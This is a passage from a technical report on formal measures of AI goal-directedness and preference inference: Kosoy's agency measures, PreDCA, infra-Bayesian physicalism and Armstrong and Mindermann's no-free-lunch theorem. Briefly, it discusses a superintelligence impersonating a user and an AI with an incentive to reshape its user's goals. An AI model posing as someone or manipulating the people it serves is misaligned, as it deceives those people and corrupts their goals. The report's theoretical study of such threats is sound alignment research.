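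This is an improvement, but the constant can be large. If two programming languages differ by 10,000 bits, as Bauwens and colleagues' rough estimate allows, a score of 90 on one machine could be zero or negative on another. No fixed number of bits can therefore serve as a general threshold for goal-directedness. Either the goal must be simpler than the behaviour by far more than the constants between the machines people might reasonably choose, or observers must agree on a machine.

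To simplify inferring goals, Kosoy defines a variant, g₀, in which the belief is known and only the utility function is unknown. This variant is less robust because it is guaranteed to change little only if the belief stays fixed when the machine used to measure K changes.

### The wrapper objection

In an online discussion of the first version, a commenter objected that a reward function like U_π is only a wrapper around the policy and adds little to its length or the computation it needs. This seemed to undermine Kosoy's distinction between goal-directed policies and others.

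Kosoy answered that her definition discards such rewards because it subtracts their complexity. If U contains a copy of π, then C(U) is about equal to C(π), and g is about zero. A wrapper that adds only a little to the policy is still far too complex for her purposes, because the goal has to be much simpler than the policy.

The commenter replied that this could never happen, because anyone can read the policy off such a reward function, so C(π) is at most C(U) plus a small constant. Kosoy agreed, but only for rewards of this kind.

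The hash example above shows why the restriction matters. A reward for printing one particular 200-bit string takes about 200 bits to specify, and the policy can read the string off it, so g is about zero. A reward for any input whose hash ends in 200 zeros takes 110 bits and justifies the same behaviour. Finding a suitable input requires a search, so the wrapper argument does not apply, and g is 90. Since the definition uses whichever goal gives the highest score, the first reward does not lower the result.

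The reply works against wrapped utility functions, but it would not have helped against the coin-toss example, where the policy is hidden in the belief.

### Kosoy's conjectures

Kosoy considers two other ways to define the measure. One replaces the length K of the shortest policy that does as well as π with minus the logarithm of the total weight of all such policies. The shortest policy contributes at least 2^−K to that total, so this version cannot exceed g by more than a constant. The other version also averages over goals and machines instead of choosing the best pair. Kosoy lists as an open problem whether either version agrees with g up to a constant.

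| Conjecture or question | Status |
|---|---|
| Chance rarely produces goal-directed policies: the average score of randomly generated policies is limited by the complexity of the process that generates them | Unproved for the 2023 measure. The coin-toss policy appears to refute it for the first version (worked out here) |
| For every n, some policy scores between n and f(n), where f grows slowly | Kosoy is looking for the slowest-growing f |
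| For infinitely many n, some policy that runs on a machine with n states has a score proportional to n | Open. The score is at most of order n log n |
| The alternative definitions agree with g up to a constant | Open |
| Highly goal-directed policies have nearly definite goals and beliefs | Kosoy thinks her first formal statement is false, but that another version might work |
| If AIXI has the same optimal policy for two utility functions, they are locally equivalent | False as stated. Other versions might be true |

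The first conjecture matters because random policies are usually complex. A process that tosses a coin for every action can be described very briefly, but a typical record of 1,000 tosses takes about 1,000 bits to describe. If the conjecture holds, almost none of those bits count towards a goal.

The last two conjectures concern whether a high score identifies the goal. Kosoy counts a utility function as a candidate for a policy's goal if it attains the policy's score or comes close. She does not expect a stable answer for every system, because there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, but she hopes for one when the score is very high. Such an answer would count against Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences.

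In her first formal statement, Kosoy claimed that if a policy scores high under two different pairs of goals and beliefs, then a policy optimal for one pair is also nearly optimal for the other. One commenter objected that this would not recover the utility function, since different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that the aim was to serve the unknown goal, not necessarily to identify it. One might study a policy that does well with limited computing power and infer how to pursue the same goal with more.

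*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes the more ambitious claim that if AIXI has the same optimal policy for two computable utility functions, then around every possible history the two functions differ only in scale and by an added constant. Other changes to a utility function can change the optimal policy even if they preserve the ranking of outcomes. For example (with numbers chosen for this report), a sure utility of 0.6 is better than a coin toss between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5. Squaring all utilities lowers the sure outcome to 0.36 but leaves the coin toss at 0.5, so the coin toss becomes the better choice.

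The conjecture fails because parts of a utility function may never affect a choice. A commenter asked about changing the value of a strange Go position that the best strategy never reaches. Kosoy accepted the point and gave a simple counterexample that sets the utility to zero for everything after an action the optimal policy never chooses. The policy remains optimal, but the new utility function is not locally equivalent to the original.

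One proposed repair was to let utility depend only on observations, not on actions. Another commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gave a counterexample to that version too. It uses two utility functions that depend, through different formulas, on the length of the initial run of identical observations. Under a suitable universal prior, always taking one particular action is optimal for both. This policy is trivial to compute, so it is far from perfectly goal-directed. The commenter suspected that the problem would persist for policies with infinite scores, but had no concrete example.

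Inferring beliefs and utilities together adds another ambiguity, because different combinations can describe the same decision problem. In a simple example made up for this report, doubling an outcome's probability and halving its utility leaves its contribution to expected utility unchanged. Kosoy therefore suggests recovering the product of probability and utility instead of each separately.

Even a successful version might be hard to use for Kosoy's purpose, which is to build an AI system that pursues a person's goals better than the person does. She expects that the utility function can be inferred more or less exactly only from a policy with an extremely high score. But such a policy is already close to optimal, so there is little left to improve. At lower scores, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it better. Kosoy concludes that the AI system needs some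 advantage over the person, such as faster hardware or the ability to run computations that the person cannot.

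## How can a program inside a larger world be scored and given a goal?

Kosoy's measure g(π) takes a policy and its inputs and outputs as given. A person, or a program running inside a larger world, doesn't come with a list of inputs and outputs. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks whether a human's inputs are the light on the retina or the voltages at the surface of the cortex, and whether inner monologue counts as an output. A person's policy also includes what they would have done in situations that never arose, and watching them doesn't reveal that.

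Kosoy treats the person as a program that the world runs. She developed this idea for PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal for an AI system that would find whoever switched it on, infer that person's goal and pursue it. Such a system has to identify which programs around it are agents and what goal each agent has. PreDCA uses the g-factor to score a program against a goal.

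### The g-factor

For a program G and a utility function U,

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ], with π drawn from ξ.

- G* is the policy that G implements.
- ⌈G⌉ marks G's place in the world, the boundary across which inputs arrive and actions leave.
- π is an alternative policy, and ξ is the prior from which it comes.
- U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility the world would have if the program in G's place followed π.

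The g-factor is optimization power with policies as the outcomes and ξ as the baseline.

The utility function includes the program's place in the world because some goals refer to whoever holds them. For example, "maximise my own happiness" means something different for each program that holds it, unlike "maximise Alice's happiness".

The best-known summary of PreDCA gives this formula correctly but describes the probability as the chance that a random policy does *worse* than G*. Taken literally, this would reverse the scale. A policy that only one alternative in 1,024 can match would have a g-factor of about 0.001 instead of 10, and the worst policy would have an infinite one. The confusion may come partly from Kosoy's notation, which uses losses instead of utilities and so reverses the inequality.

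### From the g-factor to a goal

A program can have a high g-factor for many goals at once. PreDCA weighs them by the length of their descriptions:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ] = 2^(g(G|U) − K(U)).

The exponent, g(G|U) − K(U), is the agency score of G with goal U. A goal's weight doubles with each additional bit of g-factor and halves with each additional bit of description length. The most probable goal is therefore the one with the highest agency score.

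Suppose, with invented numbers, that G steers a cart to a depot by making 1,000 two-way choices without observing anything. Half of the choices matter for reaching the depot. G's policy takes 60 bits to describe. A 40-bit policy would reach the depot equally well, and the extra 20 bits in G's policy describe quirks of its route. The table compares three goals under two choices of ξ. The uniform prior gives all 2^1,000 sequences of choices equal weight.

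| Goal | K(U) | g, universal ξ | Agency score | g, uniform ξ | Agency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the depot | 15 | 40 | 25 | 500 | 485 |
| No preference | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Do exactly what G does | 70 | 60 | −10 | 1,000 | 930 |

Under the universal prior, the goal "reach the depot" beats its nearest rival by 30 bits, or about a billion to one. Under the uniform prior, the goal "do exactly what G does" wins by 445 bits. If G made 2,000 choices and nothing else changed, that goal would win by 945 bits.

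### The choice of policy prior

The uniform prior fails because it gives a full bit of credit for every choice that a goal prescribes, even if a short program prescribes them all. "Do exactly what G does" prescribes every choice, so no goal can have a higher g-factor. Its description is 55 bits longer than that of "reach the depot", so in the example it would score lower than that goal only if more than 945 of the 1,000 choices mattered for reaching the depot. A commenter on the summary of PreDCA pointed out that once a person has taken more actions than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the inferred goal becomes something like "act exactly as this brain would". The reply was that ξ should be a simplicity prior.

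With a simplicity prior, the posterior always exists (the argument is worked out here). The g-factor is at most about K(G*) for any goal, for the same reason that optimization power is finite under the universal prior. The weights 2^−K(U) add up to at most 1 over all goals, so the sum of 2^(g(G|U) − K(U)) is at most about 2^K(G*). Because this sum is finite, dividing each term by it gives probabilities that add up to 1.

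The same limit prevents copied goals from scoring high. "Do exactly what G does" takes at least about as many bits to describe as G's policy, so its agency score is roughly zero or less. As with Kosoy's measure g(π), only a goal much simpler than the behaviour can score well above zero. The highest agency score over all goals is nearly g₀, the variant of Kosoy's measure in which the belief is known, except that the agency score counts the total weight of the policies that do as well, not just the shortest one.

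With a uniform prior, a posterior exists for any finite number of choices, because every policy has a nonzero share. But each policy's share shrinks towards zero as the number of choices grows, so for a program that runs forever, the formula would divide by zero.

Even with a good prior, the formula is also not quite Bayes' rule (this is another of this report's own derivations). Bayes' rule needs the probability that a system with goal U would follow G*, and for each goal these probabilities must add up to 1 over all policies. In place of these probabilities, the formula in effect uses the weight of a policy divided by the share of policies that do at least as well. For "no preference", these numbers add up to 1. For a goal whose best policy has weight p, they can add up to as much as 1 + ln(1/p). If p is 2^−100, this is about 70, so the formula can give such a goal a score up to 6 bits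 too high. This bias is small compared with a lead of 30 bits, but it could change the result when scores are close.

### A limit set by the world

The interpreter argument applies to the agency score as well. Suppose a program of c bits can work out the best policy for any goal from a description W of the world that includes G's place in it. The best policy then takes at most K(U) + K(W) + c bits to describe. It does at least as well as G*, so under a universal ξ the g-factor is at most about K(U) + K(W) + c. Subtracting K(U) gives

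g(G|U) − K(U) ≤ K(W) + constant.

The score partly measures the world in which the program runs. If the world takes 400 bits to describe and the planner takes 300, no program scores much above 700, however well it performs. A flawless Go player in a world with only a board and a simple opponent may score lower than a mediocre player in a complicated world.

If the only way to specify G's place is to give its source code, the description of the world is at least as long as the program, and the limit adds nothing to the ceiling of K(G*) that already applies. The limit matters when a short phrase such as "the program that controls the cart" is enough to specify G's place.

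As with the earlier measures, the score has no upper limit if no program can compute the best policy. But when the world contains the agent, Kosoy has no counterpart to AIXI with an infinite score. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says an ideal agent seems impossible to define in that setting, so a measure of agency has to work without one.

Penalising computing time would raise the limit, since the planner's running time would count too. In a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that a realistic measure should rest on a "frugal universal prior", which favours simple hypotheses and covers sophisticated models of the real world, while still letting an agent find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a reasonable time. Finding such a prior is still an open problem. Using one would also bring back part of the problem (this is the report's own inference). If good plans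 are quick to compute, a short and fast program can produce them from the goal and the hypothesis. A policy could then score far above the limit only by doing better than these nearly optimal plans.

### Which programs does a world run?

An observer has to know which programs are running to use the g-factor, but physics describes particles and fields, not programs. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, provides a test of which programs are running.

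Each hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of all programs. "Infra-Bayesian" means the belief is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, and an agent judges each policy by its worst expected result within the set. Such a belief can leave a program's output open without assigning probabilities to the alternatives.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by Filan, Kosoy explains the test informally, using a program that outputs 0 or 1. The test compares what the hypothesis predicts about the physical world if the output is 0 with what it predicts if the output is 1. If the two predictions have no outcome in common, the world runs the program. If they are identical, there is no reason to think that it does. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that it does.

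Suppose a faulty screen shows the program's output, 0 or 1, correctly with probability 0.9 and shows the other digit otherwise. If the output is 0, the screen shows 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. If the output is 1, these probabilities are swapped. The two predictions overlap by 0.1 on each digit, or 0.2 in total, so the world runs the program with a probability of at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

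An agent can use the test to find itself. Its source code is a program that takes a history of observations and produces an action. In Kosoy's example, the agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It assumes first that its program outputs "raise the left hand" on the input "red room", then that it outputs "raise the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world runs the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts the red room.

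This replaces what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which translate the state of the world into what a particular agent sees. Bridge rules are long, and they make odd hypotheses look simple. She imagines someone throwing a towel over an AI system's camera. For a system that describes the world through its own observations, "physics changes when all the pixels turn black" is barely longer than "physics stays the same". The same hypothesis would be extremely complicated in a description of the world as a whole, because one camera has no special role there.

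The test detects whether a program runs, but not how many times. Kosoy considers the number of copies undefined. She asked Filan to imagine two servers running the same AI program in different rooms, then in the same room, then a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. There is no clear point at which two copies become one. In the g-factor, replacing G with π therefore changes the program's output wherever the world runs it, not just in one chosen machine.

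### The bridge transform

The bridge transform applies the test to all programs together. It starts with the joint belief about physics and program outputs, then adds to each possible state of the world a set containing every combination of outputs that the physical facts leave open.

As a made-up example, suppose there are only two programs, A and B, and each outputs 0 or 1. A screen shows A's output, which is 1, and nothing in the world depends on B. The set then contains the combinations 10 and 11, with A's output first. A's output is fixed, so the world runs A, but it need not run B. Suppose instead that the world has a lamp in place of the screen, that the lamp lights up when the two outputs are equal, and that it is on. The set then contains 00 and 11, because the physical facts establish that the outputs agree but don't fix either one.

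The transform accepts a set of outputs only if replacing the true outputs with any others in the set never produces a combination of outputs and physics that the original belief excludes. The original belief therefore has to leave outputs open. If it fixes the result of 2 + 2, there is no alternative to swap in, so that calculation counts as running in every world. If ordinary probability distributions were used in place of sets, nearly every program would count as running all the time.

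Whether a program runs seems to depend partly on what the observer already knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an observer who has learned a program's output is also part of the world, so the output has left a physical trace. They suggest that a theory of when observers agree might settle whether these facts are objective, but they don't provide one. Until someone does, two observers with different knowledge could disagree about which agents exist, even if they used the same universal machine and the same ξ.

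The transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a program that leaves no trace in a coarse description of the world may leave one in a finer description. Combined with the worst-case rule, this restricts the goals an agent can have. An agent that dislikes some program running can never rule out that the program is running, so it always assumes that it is, and the dislike doesn't affect its choices. In the original theory, running more programs could therefore never make a world worse.

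Kosoy calls this the monotonicity principle and illustrates it with an agent that can see only a red room or a green room. The principle requires that seeing neither room be the worst case and seeing both be the best. A person who would rather see nothing than the red room has a goal that the theory doesn't allow. Humans can imagine fates worse than death, so a method for inferring human goals would have had to exclude some of the most plausible candidates. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now includes a note that a "seemingly satisfactory solution" exists.

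### Computations as part of behaviour

Physicalism also makes the score depend on the computations an agent uses. In the extended setting described earlier, the agent has a computer, and its policy covers the programs it runs there. Someone who attributes such a policy to a system inside a world must check that the world runs those programs.

In an example made up here, two chess players always make the same moves, but one searches through positions on a computer and the other reads the moves from a list. An observer can't describe the second player as searching, because the world doesn't run the search. Kosoy treats the condition that the world runs the agent's computations as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, since it doesn't establish that the computations cause what the agent observes. If a neighbour happened to run the same search, the second player would meet the condition.

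Describing an agent now also requires describing its computer and how the agent reads the results. Kosoy suggests that the measure might have to penalise the length of this description. That seems necessary, because otherwise the jostling atoms in a rock might pass as a computer under a sufficiently contrived reading. She also proposes treating the computer's power as a second aspect of intelligence, alongside the g-factor. She speculates that such a measure, applied to humans, would classify part of a person's inner life as input and output between the person and an internal computer.

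The physicalist version thus depends on more than behaviour, but not on every detail of a mechanism. Computations matter only if the agent chooses to run them. Two programs that implement the same policy differently, without using the computer, have the same g-factor in the same place.

### From PreDCA to superimitation

In PreDCA, an AI system applies these tools to many hypotheses about the world. Under each hypothesis, it looks for precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented the system from existing by acting differently. The person who pressed the start button is a precursor, and so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. Infinitely many programs fit any observed behaviour, so the system models each precursor with the fitting program that has the highest agency score. It then looks among the precursors for the user, who should be causally close to the system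 when it starts and have a g-factor in the human range.

The upper end of that range is meant to exclude hypotheses in which a distant superintelligence simulates the system's surroundings and poses as its user. It may not work without a penalty on computing time (worked out here). The 300-bit planning method from the last section becomes arbitrarily powerful given enough time. Aimed at a person's goal U, it would do at least as well as the person, so the person's g-factor for U is at most about K(U) + 300, plus the few bits that set the method's running time. The superintelligence could be that same program, and its g-factor for U would have almost the same upper limit. The two g-factors could therefore be too close to distinguish the person from the superintelligence, even though the superintelligence is vastly more capable.

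By 2023, Kosoy had revised the proposal and renamed it Physicalist Superimitation. She now calls it Computational Superimitation, and the underlying theory is now called Formal Computational Realism. The version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still uses the bridge transform to determine which computations a world runs, but it uses the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure to identify which of them are agents.

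This change matters when a person has false beliefs. The g-factor measures how well a program's policy would do under the observer's hypothesis about the world. Someone who waters a plastic plant does nothing for any living plant, so the watering doesn't raise their g-factor for "keep plants alive". The later measure fits a goal and a belief together, so it can attribute to the person the belief that the plant is real. The extra bits needed to describe that belief count against this interpretation.

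The later version also identifies the user differently. The AI system starts up in a room with one person, who can see everything it outputs while it observes much of what they do. No other agent should be in such a tight causal loop with it. The system discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. It infers the goal from the user as they were before it could influence them, so it has no incentive to make them easier to satisfy.

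Kosoy has not settled which form of the measure fits humans. One option is to model people as physicalist agents, who regard themselves as programs that the world runs. The other is to give each person a fixed boundary and a belief about what lies outside it, as in the measure g(π). Under the second option, the AI system would have to translate a goal about the person's own experiences into one about the computations the world runs. At the time, the monotonicity principle could have distorted that translation.

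Her later list of new work on the agenda includes an interpretation of quantum mechanics, the proposed solution to the monotonicity problem and several results on agents that run their own computations, but no proof that the agency measure picks out the systems people would call agents. The proposal as a whole remains informal.

### A goal the person might not endorse

A commenter on the summary of PreDCA objected that the method would extract a goal from a flawed human brain, not the goal the person would have if they were much wiser. The commenter compared happiness as measured by certain chemical states of the brain with happiness that the person would endorse on reflection, which excludes keeping blissful brains in vats. An ordinary person's behaviour promotes both about equally well, so the g-factors are similar, but the second goal probably takes longer to describe. If the descriptions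 take 200 and 260 bits (invented numbers), the posterior probability of the chemical goal is about 2^60 times that of the other.

One possible answer is that a policy includes what the person would do if they were offered a vat. Suppose they would refuse. If such offers are likely, a short policy of accepting them does better by the chemical goal than the person does, so the person's g-factor for that goal drops to at most the length of the short policy. The endorsed goal can then win. But if such offers are very unlikely, refusing them hardly changes the expected utility, and the winning goal depends on the 60 bits. The objection is therefore strongest for situations that the person is unlikely to meet but that a powerful AI system could bring about.

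Kosoy answers a broader objection, that humans are too irrational to have utility functions. She points out that people recognise irrational behaviour as a mistake and often change it once they learn about it. She therefore attributes such behaviour to limited information and computing power, errors that more experience would correct, or noise, rather than to the person's preferences. She also argues that asking whether an AI system is aligned with someone already assumes that the person has reasonably definite values. She compares such values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

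This is a reasonable defence of modelling a person as having a goal. It doesn't help us choose between the two kinds of happiness, because the person in the commenter's example makes no mistake that would reveal the difference.

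## Does preferring simple explanations pick out the right goal?

An observer who calls an action a mistake assumes something about what the person wanted. Someone who eats a second dessert may have failed to stick to a diet, or may just have wanted the dessert. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot infer the goal and the mistakes together from behaviour, even by preferring simple explanations.

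Their argument is about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behavior. Its methods usually assume either that people choose perfectly or that they are noisily rational, choosing an action more often the more valuable it is. But people's errors are often systematic, and a method that models errors as random will treat a repeated error as evidence that the person wants its result.

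### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a policy π picks one action in each state. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and utility is the sum of these rewards over time. A planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's reasoning, including the flaws. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

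Watching for longer can't help, because the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This makes the problem worse than the more familiar one in which two goals lead a perfect planner to the same actions, because in that case the observer can look for another environment where the actions differ.

The no-free-lunch theorem for inferring preferences states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. So a chess champion's games are compatible with wanting to lose. Bayes' rule doesn't solve this, because the probability of the behaviour given a goal depends on how probable each planner is, and the behaviour doesn't determine that.

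The theorem matters to anyone who wants to help the person. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the best achievable utility and the utility a policy earns. For any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

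A short proof (worked out here) compares a reward function R with its negative. Suppose the best policy earns 10 under R, the worst earns 0 and the helper's earns 6. The helper's regret is 4 if the person wants R and 6 if the person wants −R. The two regrets always add up to the difference between the best and worst policies' rewards under R, so one of them must be at least half that difference.

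### Three degenerate pairs

A simplicity prior usually gets around no-free-lunch theorems. Here it would give each pair a weight of 2^−K(p, R). Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy π and that this prior favours:

- The indifferent planner with zero reward. The person wants nothing, and the planner returns π whatever the reward function is.
- The greedy planner with the obedience goal for π, written as a reward function R_π. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
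- The anti-greedy planner with the reward function −R_π. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the prescribed action is the only one that the person dislikes.

Each pair takes only a constant number of bits more than π itself, because each can be built from the shortest program for π. The indifferent pair adds a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore the reward function. The greedy pair adds the obedience goal's comparison of actions and a loop that finds the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to the greedy pair.

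No compatible pair can be much shorter than π either, because running the planner on the reward function produces π. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a constant for every compatible pair. Combined with the previous step, this means each degenerate pair is at most a constant longer than the shortest compatible pair.

A similar argument applies to the pair (p, R) that a human judge would call reasonable. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward function as its negative, because the two reversals cancel. The reversals take only a few bits to write, so a preference for short descriptions barely distinguishes what someone wants from its opposite.

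Both results are theorems for any programming language in which the operations just described take at most c bits. The claim that c is small in a reasonable language is a judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language that encodes the reasonable pair as the single digit 0. Penalising computing time, as a speed prior does, doesn't obviously help. According to Armstrong, the argument still applies directly to the indifferent planner, and to the other two pairs with one more assumption.

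### A woman who is always late

Suppose a woman always arrives ten minutes late (an example made up for this report). If a trip takes t minutes, she sets out t − 10 minutes before the appointment. A friend would say she wants to be on time but underestimates every trip. In the model, R is 1 if she sets out exactly t minutes ahead and 0 otherwise, and her planner picks the action that would be best if the trip were ten minutes shorter.

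| Reading | What she wants | How she plans | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To arrive on time | Well, except that she underestimates trips | Get her to leave ten minutes earlier |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Leaves t − 10 minutes ahead regardless | Anything at all |
| Greedy | To leave t − 10 minutes ahead | Perfectly | Make sure she keeps doing it |
| Anti-greedy | To leave at any other time | Picks the worst action | Stop her from leaving t − 10 minutes ahead |
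| Reasonable, reversed | Not to arrive on time | Picks the worst action for a shorter trip | Make sure she is never on time |

All five readings predict the same departures on every possible trip. So does a sixth, in which she wants to arrive ten minutes late and plans perfectly.

### Is the reasonable pair longer?

The theorems show that the degenerate pairs are short, but not that the reasonable pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support that second claim with arguments they call mostly qualitative, and they label the conclusion a conjecture. They can't prove it because "reasonable" means compatible with human judgements about rationality, and formally defining that would nearly solve the original problem.

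Their main argument is that a reasonable pair determines how large each error is. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. For any pair, one can calculate the regret in every state, and for a reasonable pair the result is a long list of irregular numbers. For the indifferent and greedy pairs it is zero everywhere, and for the anti-greedy pair the person loses 1 at every step. (The paper gives this as a regret of −1, but by its own definition the sign should be positive.)

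Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these numbers don't follow from the policy, because judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants in a study of a decision puzzle disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people say they value. Picking one reasonable pair therefore adds information about whoever judged it reasonable.

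That seems right, but the amount may be small. Singling out one judgement among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits (worked out here), far fewer than describing a person would take. But under a universal prior, an explanation 20 bits longer than its rival gets only about a millionth of the rival's weight.

The last argument is that people have searched for thousands of years, without success, for a simple route from behaviour to goals. This is weak evidence, because a short program can be very hard to find and nobody has been able to search through programs in order of length.

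### Could Occam's razor suffice after all?

One critic of the paper accepts its theorems but disputes its conjecture. A reasonable pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour might be the reasonable pair itself. Every degenerate pair would then contain a copy of the reasonable pair plus a wrapper, so it would be slightly longer. The reasonable pair also contains facts about biases that the policy lacks, but this doesn't matter, because any program for the policy includes some details that the policy doesn't determine.

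A standard identity for program lengths makes the disagreement exact (the application is worked out here). Let π* be the shortest program for the behaviour. For any compatible pair, up to a constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*).

The last term is the number of bits needed to specify the pair given π*. For the degenerate pairs, it is a small constant. The critic hypothesizes that it is also small for the reasonable pair, because π* already consists of a planner and a reward function. Armstrong replies that this would require a simple way to extract a person's biases from π*, and that nobody has found one. He adds that if n programs of about the right length produce the behaviour, picking the right one takes log₂ n bits.

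With invented lengths, here is how the readings compare for the woman's simple habit and for a person whose varied behaviour is easiest to generate from the reasonable pair:

| Description | Simple habit | Varied behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone | 12 bits | 1,001 bits |
| Indifferent pair | 15 | 1,004 |
| Greedy pair | 21 | 1,010 |
| Anti-greedy pair | 23 | 1,012 |
| Reasonable pair | 28 | 1,000 |
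| Reasonable pair, reversed | 30 | 1,002 |

If these five pairs are the only candidates, the reasonable pair gets a posterior probability of about 1 in 8,000 for the habit and 76% for the varied behaviour. But even for the varied behaviour, the reversed pair gets 19%, and it would come out ahead in a language that made it three bits shorter. So even if the critic's hypothesis is true, the inferred goal could still depend on the choice of language.

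The critic also argues that the paper's argument proves too much. Physicists split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and that split has degenerate versions too. One pairs an empty void with the law "then everything happens as it did", and another pairs initial conditions that already list every event with laws that do nothing. The critic sees no reason why such pairs should discredit Occam's razor here if they don't discredit it in physics.

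Armstrong answers that physicists mainly want predictions. With all the data and unlimited computing power they would be finished, whereas someone who could predict every human action would still have to decide which part of the person to call the goal. The critic replies that physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and for that they need the right split. Another participant raised a difference that seems more important: the same laws act on one state of the world after another, so the record contains many examples of what they do, but an observer sees a person's planner applied to only one reward function.

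The analogy with physics fails most clearly for the reversed pair. A physicist can use a theory with two cancelling minus signs in place of the original, because both make the same predictions. But a helper who has to maximise R cannot treat R and −R as interchangeable.

Adding a rule against the degenerate pairs doesn't help much either. Armstrong says two bits of information would exclude them, but other pairs almost as degenerate would take their place. Excluding those too would eventually mean specifying the right answer by hand.

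For the critic's hypothesis to hold, a person's errors must come from shared flaws in their planning (this is this report's inference). If the woman also underestimates how long it takes to write a report or paint a room, one flaw in the planner explains all three habits, and a program that separates the flaw from her goals can be shorter than a list of habits. If her errors are unrelated, describing each one as a taste takes about as many bits as describing it as an error, so program length gives no reason to call it an error. The critic also doubts the hypothesis, partly because the shortest program for a human may have many components and no clean division into goals and planning. People would then have to argue about which components to count as the goal.

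### What people say about their own mistakes

What people say can't by itself reveal their goals, because speech is also an action. If the woman says "I should have left earlier", that seems to exclude the greedy reading, but the policy already includes her remark, so every degenerate pair predicts it. Armstrong likewise argues that, in general, an observer needs some assumption about when people tell the truth before their words count as evidence about goals.

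Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that humans share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong thinks this shared understanding also makes the reasonable reading feel simpler than it is, just as social skills feel simple but are very hard to program.

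Normative assumptions need not describe a person completely. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit regular errors. The method allows for biases but assumes that the person is close enough to noisy rationality for the adjustment to reach the correct planner. It avoids the reversed reading because a planner that reliably picks the worst action is far from noisy rationality.

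### Requiring the goal to be much simpler than the behaviour

Kosoy's measure g(π) rules out all three degenerate pairs, though applying it to them is this report's own work. Zero reward and R_π score about zero, as does any goal that is constant or copies the behaviour. Under −R_π, the behaviour earns the lowest possible reward, so even the simplest policy does at least as well. Subtracting the complexity of the goal then leaves a score far below zero. The same reasoning rules out the reversal of a reasonable goal, provided the person does well when judged by the original.

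This works because the measure fixes the planner. A policy can score highly only by doing well at its goal, given its beliefs. Orseau and colleagues also fix the planner, but their error rate can go up to 1, which allows something close to the anti-greedy planner.

With the planner fixed, a regular error has to be explained as either a false belief or a preference. The woman never arrives on time, so if her beliefs are correct, she gets no credit under the goal of punctuality. She could believe that trips are ten minutes shorter than they are, but updating from a universal prior would normally correct that belief after enough late arrivals. A belief stubborn enough to survive them takes extra bits to describe, so the shorter explanation is probably that she wants to be ten minutes late.

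The same can happen to a highly capable agent. Suppose a strong chess player never castles, having wrongly learned as a child that it is a bad move, and we hold the player's beliefs fixed at the correct ones. To use invented numbers, describing the goal "win" takes 100 bits, and the simplest policy that wins as often as the player does takes 900. Describing "win without castling" takes 110 bits, and the simplest policy that achieves this goal as often as the player does takes 930. The scores are 800 and 820, so the measure favours the goal that includes the mistake.

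Agents that make random mistakes raise another difficulty. *Goal-directedness*, a post on imperfect reasoning and inaccurate beliefs, notes that whether an agent has a goal should be mostly independent of how competent it is, yet assuming that the agent maximises a reward gives bad predictions when it is incompetent. Kosoy's measure compares the agent's performance with that of other policies instead of predicting its actions, so a few mistakes don't rule out a goal. But as the agent's performance falls, simpler policies can match it, and the score falls too.

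Her conjecture that highly goal-directed policies have nearly definite goals is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the theorem allows any planner, including one that does the opposite of what the person wants, and the conjecture covers only policies that serve some goal so well that no simple policy can match them. It would leave open what a person wants in the areas where the person regularly fails to get it.

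## How much weight do programs that contain optimizers carry?

A program can predict a camera's next picture by simulating the whole universe. Such a program contains optimizers, the people and animals in that universe, but they don't choose its predictions. Other programs may contain beings who deliberately choose what the program outputs. The criteria discussed so far mostly judge a program by its behaviour, and the output of a program controlled in this way can look exactly like a camera recording.

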